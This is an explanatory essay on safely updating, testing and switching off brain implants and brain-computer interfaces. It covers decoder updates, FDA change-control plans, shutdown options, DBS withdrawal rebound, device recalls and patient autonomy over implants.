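Only a test with the user's own signals can show how a new decoder will behave for that user. The decoder may work well for 30 people and badly for the next one, whose electrodes sit a few millimetres away or who imagines movements differently, even though its digital signature is valid for all of them. A pacemaker patch is easier to test because it is the same file for every patient and engineers can check most of what it does on a bench.

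Signing updates is harder when the model is adjusted continuously. In Card's study, the software could produce and check up to 50 slightly different versions of the model in a session, far too many for the manufacturer to approve one by one. The manufacturer could instead sign the starting model and the program that adjusts it, and limit how far the adjustment may go. The user's computer would record each version it kept.

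For a larger change, a sensible first test is to run the new decoder on recordings of the user's past signals and compare its output with what the user was trying to do. The recordings should include tired evenings and noisy days as well as prompted sentences. Card and colleagues' participant reached 99.2% word accuracy when copying sentences from a screen, but in ordinary use he rated only 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct before any correction. His everyday sentences were often long, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a test using only prompted sentences would still have overstated the decoder's everyday accuracy.

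Replay suits speech decoders better than cursor decoders. Someone who sees the cursor drift left will try to move it right, and a recording can't show how they would have reacted to a different cursor. This is less of a problem for speech because the user usually finishes a sentence before responding to errors. Card and colleagues think this is why their participant's speech didn't get worse when they changed his decoder.

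The new decoder can next run beside the old one. Both receive live signals, but only the old one controls anything, and the software records where they disagree. The user can then mark which was right. This finds problems in everyday situations that the recordings missed, but it takes extra computing power. A computer beside the bed can probably supply that, but an implant with a few milliwatts to spare may not be able to.

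After that, the user tries the new decoder under supervision on something unimportant, such as a practice document. These sessions can reveal common faults but not rare ones. If a user gives 300 commands without a dangerous error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100 (3 divided by 300). An action such as sending money should therefore still need confirmation after the trial ends.

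The user also needs a way to return to the old decoder that doesn't depend on the new one. Card's participant could operate much of his system by looking at buttons, so an eye-controlled "previous version" button would work even if the new decoder produced nonsense. He wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *Living life through a brain-computer interface* that he needed a computer mouse in order to work independently, so a bad cursor update could mean losing a day's work.

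Restoring an old decoder is easier than restoring old firmware in one respect, because an outside computer has plenty of room to store it. But the user's brain signals may have changed since the old decoder was fitted to them. The software could keep the old decoder usable by continuing to recalibrate it in the background. Rebuilding it only when needed would be slow, since training Card's newer speech decoder from all the past data took 24 to 36 hours.

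### When the model controls stimulation

An error in a cursor decoder moves the cursor to the wrong place. In closed-loop stimulation, a model update changes what the device does to the brain, for example when a new seizure detector is too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

Running such a model silently is less informative because the old model's pulses alter the brain activity that both models receive. Once the new model makes a different choice from the old one, the recording no longer shows what that choice would have led to. Engineers can compare the two models' decisions up to that point and simulate the rest, but simulation can't replace a supervised session in a clinic, with fixed stimulation or the old model ready to take over. Returning to the old model stops further wrong pulses, but it can't undo a seizure or a fall that has already happened.

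Hardware can limit the damage from a malicious or faulty update because the update can't remove physical parts. A circuit can cap the current regardless of the software's settings, and a capacitor between the circuit and the electrode can block a steady current, which could injure tissue. But the manufacturer has to set one limit high enough for every patient, so clinicians need to set lower limits for each patient in a protected area that the model can't change.

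Limits on single pulses don't control how many pulses a model sends. Suppose each pulse delivers 0.18 microcoulombs of charge (3 milliamps for 60 microseconds) and the limit is 0.2. If the old model stimulates for 6 minutes in every hour and the new one for 30, every pulse is within the limit, but the brain receives five times as much stimulation. The device therefore also needs a cap on the total over an hour or a day. This cap still can't stop a model from sending a permitted number of pulses at the wrong moments.

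### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Once the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. The FDA allows this because manufacturers would rarely update their models if they had to file a new application for each retrained one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance issued in August 2025, sets out the policy. That version was still current in September 2026, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), while the FDA's separate guidance for devices without AI remained a draft.

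A plan has three parts: the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. In the December 2024 version of its guidance, which has the same structure, the FDA recommends that manufacturers specify whether a change happens automatically, and whether every device receives the same change or each patient's device changes differently. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes and suggests setting boundaries for them, so a decoder that adjusts itself every day could in principle qualify.

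The text recommends comparing each new model with both the previous version and the original, because small losses add up. If each of ten updates kept 98% of the previous version's accuracy, every step might look acceptable, but the tenth version would have only about 82% of the original's accuracy (0.98^10). Where software drives hardware, as in a stimulator, the tests should also cover the effect on the hardware. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the failure and not release the change.

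The guidance also includes questions to consider about whether the manufacturer will rerun a patient's stored data on the new model, whether users can opt out, and whether there is a plan for returning to an earlier version. It doesn't require particular answers. None of its six worked examples involves a brain implant.

In one example, a hospital monitor detects when a patient becomes unstable. The plan covers retraining it to give fewer false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new application to advertise this. By the same logic, a plan might cover a seizure detector that becomes more accurate, but not one that starts stimulating hours before a predicted seizure.

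These plans apply to products on the market or seeking authorization, so they don't cover Neuralink's implant while it is in trials. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA's priorities for the coming year, set in October 2026, include finalizing its guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lives and drafting guidance on generative AI.

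### Implant, decoder and agent

In autumn 2026 Neuralink connected its system to Grok, used as an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. A man with ALS could silently say "Hey Neuralink" and describe a task, and Grok would take control of his computer and do it. Engineers tested this during a 72-hour session in his home, according to the Russian-language news report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the features are prototypes tested with one participant, and the company has published no detailed figures on how accurately the system recognizes commands or how reliably it works with Grok.

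Three separate layers have to work for such a command to succeed. In an arrangement like this one, outsiders' access to them would probably look as follows:

| Layer | Job | Who can inspect it | Who can update it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implant | Records brain signals and sends out a reduced version | Neuralink | Neuralink |
| Decoder | Turns the signals into words | Neuralink, and the user if the app shows its output | Neuralink, plus any automatic recalibration |
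| Agent | Interprets the words and operates the computer | Grok's developer; Neuralink and the user see the requests and the results | Grok's developer, perhaps without any change to Neuralink's app |

Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel Tuesday's appointment and it cancels Thursday's. If the decoder's output was "Tuesday", the agent made the mistake. If the output was "Thursday", an engineer has to check the signals that reached the decoder. If they were normal, the fault is probably in the decoder. If they were unusual, the cause is probably the implant, the electrodes or a change in how the user was speaking. The decoder may also contain a language model, which can replace an unusual word with a more common one. Card's system used a language model to choose between possible sentences.

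This kind of tracing requires a record at each boundary, with the time and the version of every model involved. A version number may not be enough for the agent, because devices using generative AI can also change through their prompts, guardrails or user interface, according to an August 2026 FDA discussion paper described in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The records would contain the user's private requests, so the user's own computer is a better place for them than a company's server.

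Decoding errors are common enough to matter. In another early Neuralink result, one trial participant reached 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%. If that is the share of wrong words and the errors are independent, a ten-word command has a 55% chance of being entirely correct (0.942¹⁰). An agent can often guess the meaning anyway. This helps the user but makes faults harder to trace, because the decoder's error is hidden when the agent guesses right and looks like the agent's mistake when it guesses wrong.

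Showing the user the decoded command before the agent acts would catch many of these errors and provide evidence of what the user intended. Neuralink's prototype detects from brain activity when the user wants to speak, whereas earlier versions needed a physical button. People who are losing the use of their muscles need this feature, but without the button there is no separate proof that they meant to give a command.

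The technical cause of an error doesn't determine who is responsible for it. If the agent deletes a folder because the decoder decoded one word incorrectly, the error was the decoder's, but Neuralink chose to connect the two in a way that let a single word have that effect. Neuralink is also best placed to test the combination. It could, for example, run a set of stored commands through each new version of Grok on a computer that contains nothing valuable, but only if Grok's developer announces changes or keeps the old version available.

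Regulators have not decided how far a device maker's responsibility for AI models extends. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying general-purpose model as well as the manufacturer's own model, but sets no policy. The FDA's paper defines a generative AI device as one in which generative AI is integral to what the device does. An agent that books a taxi for a BCI user may fall outside that definition, even though the user can't easily reach for a mouse to stop it. The user therefore needs a way to stop the agent without also losing the use of the decoder.

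## Switching a device off from outside

People use "switching a device off" to mean several different actions. The mildest is stopping an AI agent while the decoder keeps running. A handler might also cut the radio, freeze a model that has been learning from the user, return the device to fixed settings, reduce or stop stimulation, or cut all power. Each of these can put some devices, but not all, into a *safe state*, meaning the reduced mode that does the user least harm when something is wrong.

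| Action | Trigger | Effect | Way back | Device it suits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the AI agent | The agent does something the user didn't ask for | Tasks stop, but the decoder still produces words or moves the cursor | The user restarts the agent | A BCI connected to an agent |
| Cut the radio | Someone sends unauthorized commands | No handler can read or change the device | A timer or a physical signal beside the patient turns the radio on again | An open-loop stimulator, which needs no connection to treat the patient |
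| Freeze learning | A self-adjusting decoder gets worse or trains on suspect data | The last good version keeps running, but loses accuracy as brain signals drift | An engineer checks the data and restarts learning | A BCI for speech or movement |
| Return to fixed settings | Sensing fails, or a new model behaves oddly | Stimulation continues at a level the clinic approved | A clinician turns automatic adjustment back on | Adaptive DBS |
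| Reduce or stop stimulation | The pulses themselves are doing harm | Side effects may ease, but symptoms may return | The patient's remote or the clinic's programmer | A stimulator whose fixed settings are also harmful |
| Cut all power | The device overheats or no longer responds | Everything stops, including the radio | Somebody restores power by hand, which may be impossible with an implant | A worn headset, or an exoskeleton whose wearer is sitting down |

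The actions run roughly from mild to drastic, but the order depends on the device. If someone cut the radio link, a DBS patient wouldn't feel any difference, but a BCI user would immediately lose control of the cursor because the decoder is on the other side of the link. Responsive neurostimulation has no constant stimulation level to fall back on, so its fixed setting would have to be an older detector.

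Even stopping an agent can cause trouble, because it may have cancelled one appointment without booking the next. The software should therefore keep a list of completed steps that the user can read afterwards.

### When stimulation stops

Some of the clearest measurements come from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Ooms, Blankers and colleagues (2014), in *Rebound of affective symptoms following acute cessation of deep brain stimulation*, studied 16 patients in Amsterdam whose stimulators were off for a week after at least a year of treatment. Scores for obsessions and compulsions rose by 50%, for anxiety by 80% and for depression by 83%. Anxiety and depression rebounded to about 40% above their levels before surgery.

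On these averages, a patient who scored 100 for depression before surgery would have scored about 77 with stimulation and 140 after a week without it. Quality of life fell back to roughly its level before surgery. The study included only half of the 32 patients treated at the hospital, and a week is too short to show how long the rebound lasts.

An unplanned stop can have similar effects. Foulkes and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Vora and colleagues on rebound symptoms after batteries ran out in a group of OCD patients tracked by the US National Institutes of Health. *Integrating precision medicine*, a case report, describes a man who forgot his charger on a four-day trip. After the battery ran out, his severe OCD, depression and suicidality returned over about 24 hours.

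Not every patient relapses when stimulation stops. *Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient* describes a man who received less than six months of stimulation before his battery ran out. His psychiatrist discovered this only much later, at a routine check, and he was still free of symptoms.

Tremor returns much faster. In *Rebound effect in deep brain stimulation for essential tremor*, Cooper, Ferleger and colleagues (2020) measured it with motion sensors in three people with the condition. All three had a rebound, which peaked 6.65 minutes after stimulation stopped. But in *Long-term habituation of deep brain stimulation*, Paschen, Forstenpointner and colleagues saw a rebound in only a third of their patients, and it was over within an hour. Tremor can outlast the rebound. In *Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation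 for essential tremor*, 12 patients still shook more after 72 hours without stimulation than they had with it, even though their treatment had already been losing its effect.

Switching a device off is most dangerous for patients with Parkinson's disease. A few develop deep brain stimulation (DBS) withdrawal syndrome, in which severe rigidity and slowness return along with fever, and drugs alone don't relieve the symptoms. The German guideline *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes* says the syndrome begins within hours to days and is potentially life-threatening, but describes the evidence as weak, consisting of case reports and small series.

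Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson’s Disease Patients*, reviewed the records of 210 people with DBS. The stimulator's battery had shut down in 28 of them. Most of the 28 got worse only briefly, if at all, but three, or about 11%, needed intensive care. The paper reports 1.4% because it also counts the 182 patients who never had a shutdown. With so few cases, the true rate among patients who have a shutdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%.

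Restoring stimulation quickly seems to matter most. In six of the cases that *Parkinsonism-Hyperpyrexia Syndrome* collects, the patient recovered after doctors restored stimulation, in one case by switching the device back on. Three other patients died. One received a new stimulator late, and the other two, whose implants were infected, never received one. The infections may have contributed to their deaths.

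Anyone who can stop a stimulator remotely must also be able to restart it, within minutes for a patient with tremor and within hours for one with OCD or Parkinson's. Reducing stimulation gradually might be gentler, but the studies of OCD and tremor looked at abrupt stops, so they don't show whether gradual reduction prevents a rebound.

### When a BCI stops

A rebound seems unlikely when a recording BCI stops. The user gets the lost function back when the software restarts, perhaps after a few minutes of recalibration. Ooms and colleagues measured how stopping DBS affects users, but nobody seems to have done the same for recording BCIs.

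The loss could still be severe. The man with ALS in Card's study used his BCI for more than five hours a day on average. A ten-minute interruption would annoy him if he was reading, but he might die if it happened while he was trying to tell someone that he couldn't breathe. The harm depends less on how long the interruption lasts than on what the user is doing and whether he has another way to call for help, such as an eye-controlled button. A remote stop for a speech BCI should leave that backup working, which it can't do if both run on the same computer and the command shuts the computer down.

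### Remotes, and the way back

Many patients with stimulators can already switch them off with a remote control, which may be an app on a phone. A fault in Abbott's Liberta RC, a DBS implant, showed that a remote is also useful for switching a device back on. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Liberta RC, Implantable Pulse Generator* (2024) records that stimulation turned itself off about 50 days after activation and every 50 days after that. The recall covered 302 units. The record gives the cause only as software design, but a counter overflow is a plausible explanation, because a 32-bit counter of milliseconds runs out after 49.7 days.

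By May 20, 2024, 13 patients had complained of losing stimulation, according to Abbott's *Urgent Medical Device Recall* (2024). Some had symptoms return, but all could restart treatment immediately with their own remote or the clinic's programmer. Abbott also offered to set up a sleep schedule, which would turn stimulation back on automatically within 24 hours. In August, Abbott (2024) released a correction that clinicians could install wirelessly in about 15 minutes. Until then, patients had to rely on reminders that stimulation would stop again.

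Another Abbott fault left some patients unable to turn their stimulators back on after an MRI scan. Before a scan, patients use an iPhone or iPod to put the stimulator into a mode that disables treatment, and they use the same device afterwards to end it. FDA's *Abbott Medical Recalls Proclaim and Infinity IPGs* reports that the phone or iPod could lose its connection to the implant in between, for example because its operating system had updated or the patient had deleted the app. A programmer that the clinic had previously paired with the implant could still end MRI mode. Without one, the patient might need surgery to replace an otherwise working stimulator.

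The recall covered 155,028 devices in the United States, including spinal cord stimulators as well as DBS implants. Abbott had received 186 incident reports and 73 injury reports, but no reports of deaths. The stop command had worked as intended in these cases. The design flaw was that recovery depended on a Bluetooth pairing that an ordinary phone update could break.

### Magnets

Pacemakers and defibrillators have a much simpler switch. A clinician places a strong magnet on the skin over the implant, without needing a password, programmer or network. The response depends on which functions the patient can do without. According to *Interference by Modern Smartphones and Accessories with Cardiac Pacemakers and Defibrillators*, a pacemaker switches to a fixed rate and keeps the heart beating, while a defibrillator stops treating fast rhythms but continues to pace.

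The fixed rate also indicates the battery's condition. According to *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a Medtronic pacemaker under a magnet paces at 85 beats a minute, or 65 when its battery is due for replacement.

The magnet response comes close to the limited, hands-on emergency override that would suit a brain implant. But it works regardless of who is holding the magnet or whether they meant to use it. Magnets in phones and their accessories can trigger it by accident. Most implants return to normal once the magnet is gone. On some Boston Scientific defibrillators, however, clinicians can turn on a feature that keeps treatment disabled after that, so a brief accident could leave the patient unprotected.

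Devices also respond to magnets in different ways that clinicians didn't know about. In *When the All-Purpose Tool Fails*, Kreimer, Korthals and colleagues (2025) connected 15 defibrillators and 8 pacemakers to a heart simulator and applied magnets just after ending a programmer session. Defibrillators from four manufacturers suspended shocks immediately. All seven from Biotronik did not respond to the magnet for five to seven minutes and kept delivering shocks, which could be a problem if a surgeon is about to use an electrical cutting tool. The Biotronik devices also turned shocks back on after eight hours under a magnet, while the others kept them off.

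Either choice is defensible. Automatic reactivation protects a patient if someone forgets to remove the magnet, but it could also painfully shock a dying patient whose family thinks the defibrillator is off.

### Switching off a defibrillator near the end of life

Clinicians' experience of deliberately disabling implants comes largely from dying patients, whose defibrillators can keep delivering painful shocks that no longer help. Guidance from the Heart Rhythm Society (2010), reaffirmed in March 2023, covers patients near death and those who choose to have a heart implant deactivated at other times. It also covers the rights and duties of clinicians and company staff who don't want to deactivate a device.

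According to *Multidisciplinary Approach to Ventricular Arrhythmias in the CICU*, guidelines treat disabling a defibrillator's shocks as withdrawing a treatment that has become a burden, which is ethically and legally distinct from assisted suicide or euthanasia. There is less agreement about pacemakers. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* notes that the American statement allows deactivation even if the patient isn't terminally ill, whereas the European one focuses on defibrillators in dying patients. German law on withdrawing pacemaker treatment remains unsettled.

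When a dying patient has a combined pacemaker and defibrillator, *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* recommends disabling the shocks and leaving the pacemaker on, because patients rarely notice pacing and it usually doesn't prolong dying. Doctors can do this only because the device's designers let the two functions be turned off separately.

Even with accepted guidance, the decision often comes late. al Jaff, Egorova and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting paradigms in ICD tachytherapy deactivation in the final phase of life*, reviewed 1,606 patients of a Dutch hospital who died between 2006 and 2022. Clinicians had disabled the shocks of 42% before death. The yearly share rose from 7% in 2006 to 59% in 2022, with little growth after 2014. A third of the deactivations happened on the last day of life. Some patients and doctors find the subject hard to raise; *Cardiac implantable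 electronic device upgrades and downgrades* gives "are you giving up on me?" as an example of what a patient may think.

The practice of asking early and disabling one function at a time carries over to brain implants better than the default of switching the device off near death. A dying person with Parkinson's may want stimulation to continue to the end because it relieves rigidity, and someone who speaks through a BCI may need it most in the last week of life.

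### A command or a permission that expires

A stop command works only if it reaches the device. Someone who controls the user's phone or jams the radio can block the command, and the device keeps running as before.

With an expiring permission, a function stops unless the permission is renewed. The manufacturer's server signs a permission for the function to run for, say, seven days, and the device collects a new one whenever it has a connection. To switch the function off, the manufacturer stops renewing the permission. An attacker can't keep the function running by blocking messages, because the permission still runs out. But the function also stops if the server breaks down, the user spends too long without a signal, or the company fails.

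As with a debugging permission, the device should count the time itself and reject replayed copies. A protected part of the chip also has to enforce the deadline, because malicious firmware could otherwise ignore it.

The renewal period trades one risk against the other. Suppose each of 10,000 users loses contact with the server 12 times a year, for an average of one day each time, and the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and long ones rare. The chance that a gap outlasts a renewal period of *T* days is then e^(−*T*), so each user averages 12 × e^(−*T*) wrongful stops a year.

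| Renewal period | Longest a hijacked function keeps running | Wrongful stops among 10,000 users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 1 day | about 44,000 a year |
| 3 days | 3 days | about 6,000 a year |
| 7 days | 7 days | about 110 a year |
| 14 days | 14 days | about 1 in ten years |

Real gaps probably follow the formula less closely. Long hospital stays will be more common than it predicts, and a server failure can block every user's renewal at once. The FDA notes that cyber incidents have already disabled hospital networks and medical devices, and a renewal server would be an obvious target.

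Expiry could also let an attacker stop the treatment by jamming a patient's connection for a week, without breaking any cryptography. Stimulation should therefore not depend on a renewal. Permissions should expire only for functions the user can manage without for a while, such as an AI agent, remote programming or automatic adjustment. When the permission for automatic adjustment runs out, the stimulator would return to fixed settings.

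If a clinician loses contact with a patient while programming an Abbott stimulator over the internet, the system applies a protected recovery program, according to the *Abbot 3874 User Manual*. The manual warns that switching to this program can cause unintended stimulation or loss of coordination, and tells the clinician to have another way of reaching the patient.

A device can use both methods. The stop command would normally act within seconds, and the expiring permission would limit the damage if someone blocked the command.

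### Most automatic shutdowns would be mistakes

Software that watches for attacks could shut a device down faster than any person could. Suppose 10,000 people have the same implant, and the software raises one false alarm per 10,000 device-days. Each user would get a false alarm about once every 27 years, but together the users produce 3.65 million device-days a year. If every alarm triggered an automatic shutdown, there would be 365 mistaken shutdowns a year. If the software also caught one real attack a year, 365 of the 366 shutdowns (99.7%) would be mistakes.

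Abbott's older defibrillators are a real example. About 250 of them had resets like the one that affected the woman in Virginia. No attacks were reported, so every known reset was a false alarm.

A second check would help, but even if it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and missed only 10% of real attacks, about 80% of shutdowns would still be mistakes, with 3.65 wrongful shutdowns a year for every 0.9 correct ones. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated errors, and a poor radio link might well cause errors in both.

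Whether to automate shutdown depends on how much harm a wrongful stop does, as well as on the share of stops that are mistaken. If a false alarm pauses an AI agent and delays the user by a minute, 365 false alarms a year among 10,000 people waste about six hours in total, which is worth it to prevent one emptied bank account. If each false alarm instead stopped a Parkinson's patient's stimulator, and intensive care was again needed in 3 of 28 cases, there would be about 39 such admissions a year. This estimate is too high for patients who can restart treatment with a remote, but even a few admissions would be hard to justify to prevent one attack.

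The calculation also changes if one attacker reaches many devices. With 1,000 real victims in a year and the same 365 false alarms, 73% of the shutdowns would be correct. The manufacturer could watch for a burst of alarms, since 10,000 users should produce about one false alarm a day and 50 in an hour would suggest a common cause. That cause might be an attack or a bad update that causes false alarms, in which case shutting down every implant would be about the worst possible response.

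### Staged responses and local confirmation

The first actions taken should do little harm if the alarm is false. After a single alarm, the device could pause any agent, refuse new settings and firmware, save its logs and warn the user. If the stimulation settings had changed without permission, it could restore the last ones the clinic approved. Reducing or stopping stimulation would normally wait until someone beside the patient confirmed that the pulses were doing harm. Hardware limits would still act immediately on a dangerous current, because nobody could confirm the harm in time.

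A warning on the user's phone is of little use if the attacker controls the phone. Some defibrillators already beep or vibrate when a magnet disables their shocks, and a brain stimulator with its generator in the chest could do the same. An exoskeleton should give a warning and keep supporting its wearer until they are sitting down.

If a shutdown requires the user's confirmation, the system needs a default for when the user doesn't answer, because they may be asleep or unconscious. An agent can stop. A stimulator should stay on fixed settings, and a speech decoder should keep running, since it may be the user's only way to answer. Two separate questions are whether the user should be able to overrule the clinic or the manufacturer, and whether a drastic stop should need approval from more than one of the three.

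### Testing the switch

The off switch should be tested before an attack, but a full test on a patient can cause the harm that the switch is meant to prevent. Engineers can test most of the path without switching the implant off. The manufacturer sends a signed practice command, and the implant checks it, reports what it would have done and keeps stimulating. The practice command has to be clearly different from a real one, so that changing a single bit can't turn one into the other.

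The practice run doesn't test the circuit that stops the pulses. Engineers can test that circuit on bench units connected to simulated tissue, much as Kreimer and colleagues used a simulated heart. Their results suggest also testing at awkward moments, such as just after a programmer session or after eight hours in the off state.

Some patients can probably tolerate a brief real test of the off switch in a clinic. In *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control*, a clinician switched off patients' stimulators for at least an hour, and none had adverse psychological effects. A tremor patient's symptoms could rebound strongly within minutes, so the clinic might do better to test the switch when it has to interrupt stimulation anyway, for example during a firmware update.

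BCI users can test more often, with a carer in the room and another means of communication ready. Once a week, they could stop an agent halfway through a harmless task.

Each test should include returning the device to normal operation, preferably with a replacement phone or programmer. The failures with Abbott's MRI mode occurred when the phone had changed between switching treatment off and switching it back on, so a test that used the same phone for both steps, five minutes apart, would not have revealed them.

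## Whether the user should have the final say

A patient and a clinic can disagree about whether to use a device's off switch, even when the switch works perfectly. The clinic may want to turn down a stimulator that the patient wants at full strength, or a patient may want to stop a treatment that her family thinks is keeping her alive. Sometimes other people have a stake too, such as bystanders near an exoskeleton that has started to lurch. Engineers can give any of these people control over the device, so someone has to decide whose wishes should count.

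### Settings that change the person choosing them

Clinicians already limit how far patients can adjust their own stimulators, because a wrong setting can injure them. A stronger argument for clinical control is that stimulation can change the judgement of the person choosing the setting. Some people with OCD have electrodes that stimulate part of the brain's reward circuit. Too much stimulation there can cause hypomania, a milder form of mania in which people feel unusually well and take more risks. A patient in that state may see no reason to turn the stimulator down.

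Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues (2020), in *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, interviewed 23 researchers, all but one of them involved in adaptive DBS. Thirteen (57%) raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. Some worried that patients would feel governed by a computer and others that patients would misuse the controls, so the 57% figure doesn't measure support for giving patients more control. One researcher thought it wise to let patients turn the device on or off but not adjust it.

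Some of the researchers also wanted limits on clinicians. One suggested that a doctor should need the patient's permission every time. Another saw the value of an emergency button that let a doctor turn everything off remotely, but was uneasy about a doctor having control from a distance.

The percentages are only a rough guide, because Muñoz and colleagues recruited from funded trials, partly through referrals, and asked directly about features such as automatic adjustment, which may have prompted some of the concerns. They interviewed no patients for this study, and patients may care less about having the final say than researchers expect. They cite a 2016 study by Klein in which most people with conventional DBS preferred to leave control mainly to their clinicians.

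The risk of altered judgement justifies a cap on how far patients can turn stimulation up, but clinicians may not always judge better. One interviewee imagined an adaptive stimulator that mistakes a patient's happiness at a family wedding for hypomania and adjusts itself, so that the patient's symptoms return that weekend. A clinician watching the same readings remotely could make the same mistake, whereas the patient knows about the wedding. Another interviewee suggested that the device could warn patients before turning itself down and let them override it. This could work well for involuntary movements, but a patient who really was hypomanic might override every warning.

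Some patients can make the decision while their judgement is clear. *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, a 2018 paper by Jonathan Pugh and colleagues at Oxford, discusses a real patient with severe Parkinson's disease. Stimulation restored his movement but caused mania that didn't respond to treatment. While he was competent, he chose to continue stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward rather than spend the rest of his life in bed. Doctors could assess his movement and mania, but they needed him to tell them which life he preferred.

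### When outside influence undermines autonomy

Pugh and colleagues divide autonomy into decisional autonomy, which is making decisions in light of one's own desires and plans, and practical autonomy, which is being able to carry out those decisions. They use three hypothetical patients to illustrate how someone who takes over a stimulator can damage either.

| Patient | What the outsider does | Effect on practical autonomy | Effect on decisional autonomy |
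| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alex, who has Parkinson's disease | A hacker stops or alters his stimulation | He loses the movement that treatment gave him | Possibly none |
| Betty, who has severe anorexia and no longer wants stimulation | Her parents consider taking over the device | They would override her refusal | Disputed |
| Carl, whose stimulation eases his tremor but makes him hypersexual, so he uses it only at home | A hacker turns it on while he is in town | He can move better, but in a way he had chosen to avoid | He acts on impulses that he had arranged not to have |

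What happens to Alex could also happen to someone with a hacked pacemaker. Carl's case shows that increasing people's physical abilities doesn't always increase their autonomy. Pugh and colleagues compare his case to that of a patient who refuses painkillers because she would rather be in pain and lucid than comfortable and delirious. A doctor who gave her the drugs anyway would not be respecting her autonomy, even if she felt much better.

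Betty's case is harder. Suppose her parents restart the stimulation and she begins to eat. On internalist theories of autonomy, her choice to eat is autonomous if she reflects on her desire to eat and endorses it. On externalist theories, how she came to have the desire also matters, and Betty might well object that her parents produced it by taking over her implant. Her parents could reply that anorexia had already distorted her values, so her refusal wasn't a competent decision.

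Pugh and colleagues don't choose between these theories. But if Betty approves of the stimulation afterwards, that is weak evidence that her parents were right, because the stimulation may have produced her approval as well. To justify overriding her refusal, her parents would need to show that she couldn't make the decision at the time, and her disagreeing with her family about treatment doesn't show that.

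Outside influence is much less troubling when the user has authorized it. It can even increase autonomy, for instance by helping someone resist a compulsion they reject. But adaptive DBS complicates authorization, because the patient agrees once to a device that then adjusts stimulation automatically, countless times. Pugh and colleagues ask whether handing control to an algorithm with the patient's consent is always more respectful than letting a well-meaning person intervene without that consent. One researcher interviewed by Muñoz's team had a similar worry, that the treatment a patient has agreed to is, in a sense, different at every moment.

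Pugh and colleagues also discuss freedom from domination, an idea from republican political philosophy. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. By this reasoning, people with hackable implants have lost some freedom even if nobody ever attacks them.

The argument also applies to manufacturers and clinics with legitimate access. A company that can stop an implant whenever it likes has arbitrary power over the user, however well it behaves. A clinic has much less power of this kind if it can act only under conditions the patient has accepted and must justify its actions afterwards. Some outside access is therefore compatible with the user's freedom, provided the rules bind the clinic in practice.

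### Rita Leggett's implant

The case for user control is strongest when the device has become part of how someone thinks and lives. In the NeuroVista trial, Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, received an implant that monitored her brain and warned her of seizures. "We became one," she said of the device. Its warnings gave her time to take medication or get somewhere safe. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a magazine article, she was once able to leave the hairdresser's and get into bed at home after a warning.

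In 2013, after the manufacturer of a woman's brain implant declared bankruptcy, surgeons removed the device against her wishes, as Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) recount in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*. She said she had lost an irreplaceable part of herself.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, describe her case using interviews conducted over six years. She reported that the implant had made her more able to act and given her a sense of continuity, and that losing it caused lasting trauma. Gilbert and colleagues call this the first reported case in which removing a BCI caused persistent harm of this kind, and say it may be evidence that the removal infringed a patient's rights.

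One case can show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports that four of the first six people to test such an implant for epilepsy felt more in control of their daily activities, and one of the four felt fused with the device. In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) contrasts Leggett with another woman in the trial, who had pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist. The same kind of implant made her feel sick all the time and out of control. Engineers therefore can't tell from a device's design whether it will become part of its user.

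Cassinadri and Ienca argue that the removal violated Leggett's rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Cognitive liberty is control over one's own mental states, free from outside interference. Mental integrity is protection from mental harm caused by unauthorized interference. The right to psychological continuity protects a person's identity over time.

They reach the same conclusion under two rival views of the mind. If the mind is in the brain alone, Leggett lost a device that supported her ability to plan and make decisions. If the mind can also include a tool that someone relies on closely enough, she lost part of her mind.

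The argument depends more on how one defines the rights. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017), Ienca and Andorno proposed a right to mental integrity. They defined a violation as requiring both direct access to neural signals and manipulation of them. Removing a device that only monitored the brain and gave warnings hardly fits that definition. Cassinadri's later definition covers significant influences that bypass a person's reasoning, lack consent and cause mental harm. It fits Leggett's case better, but a sceptic could object that Cassinadri partly designed it to do so.

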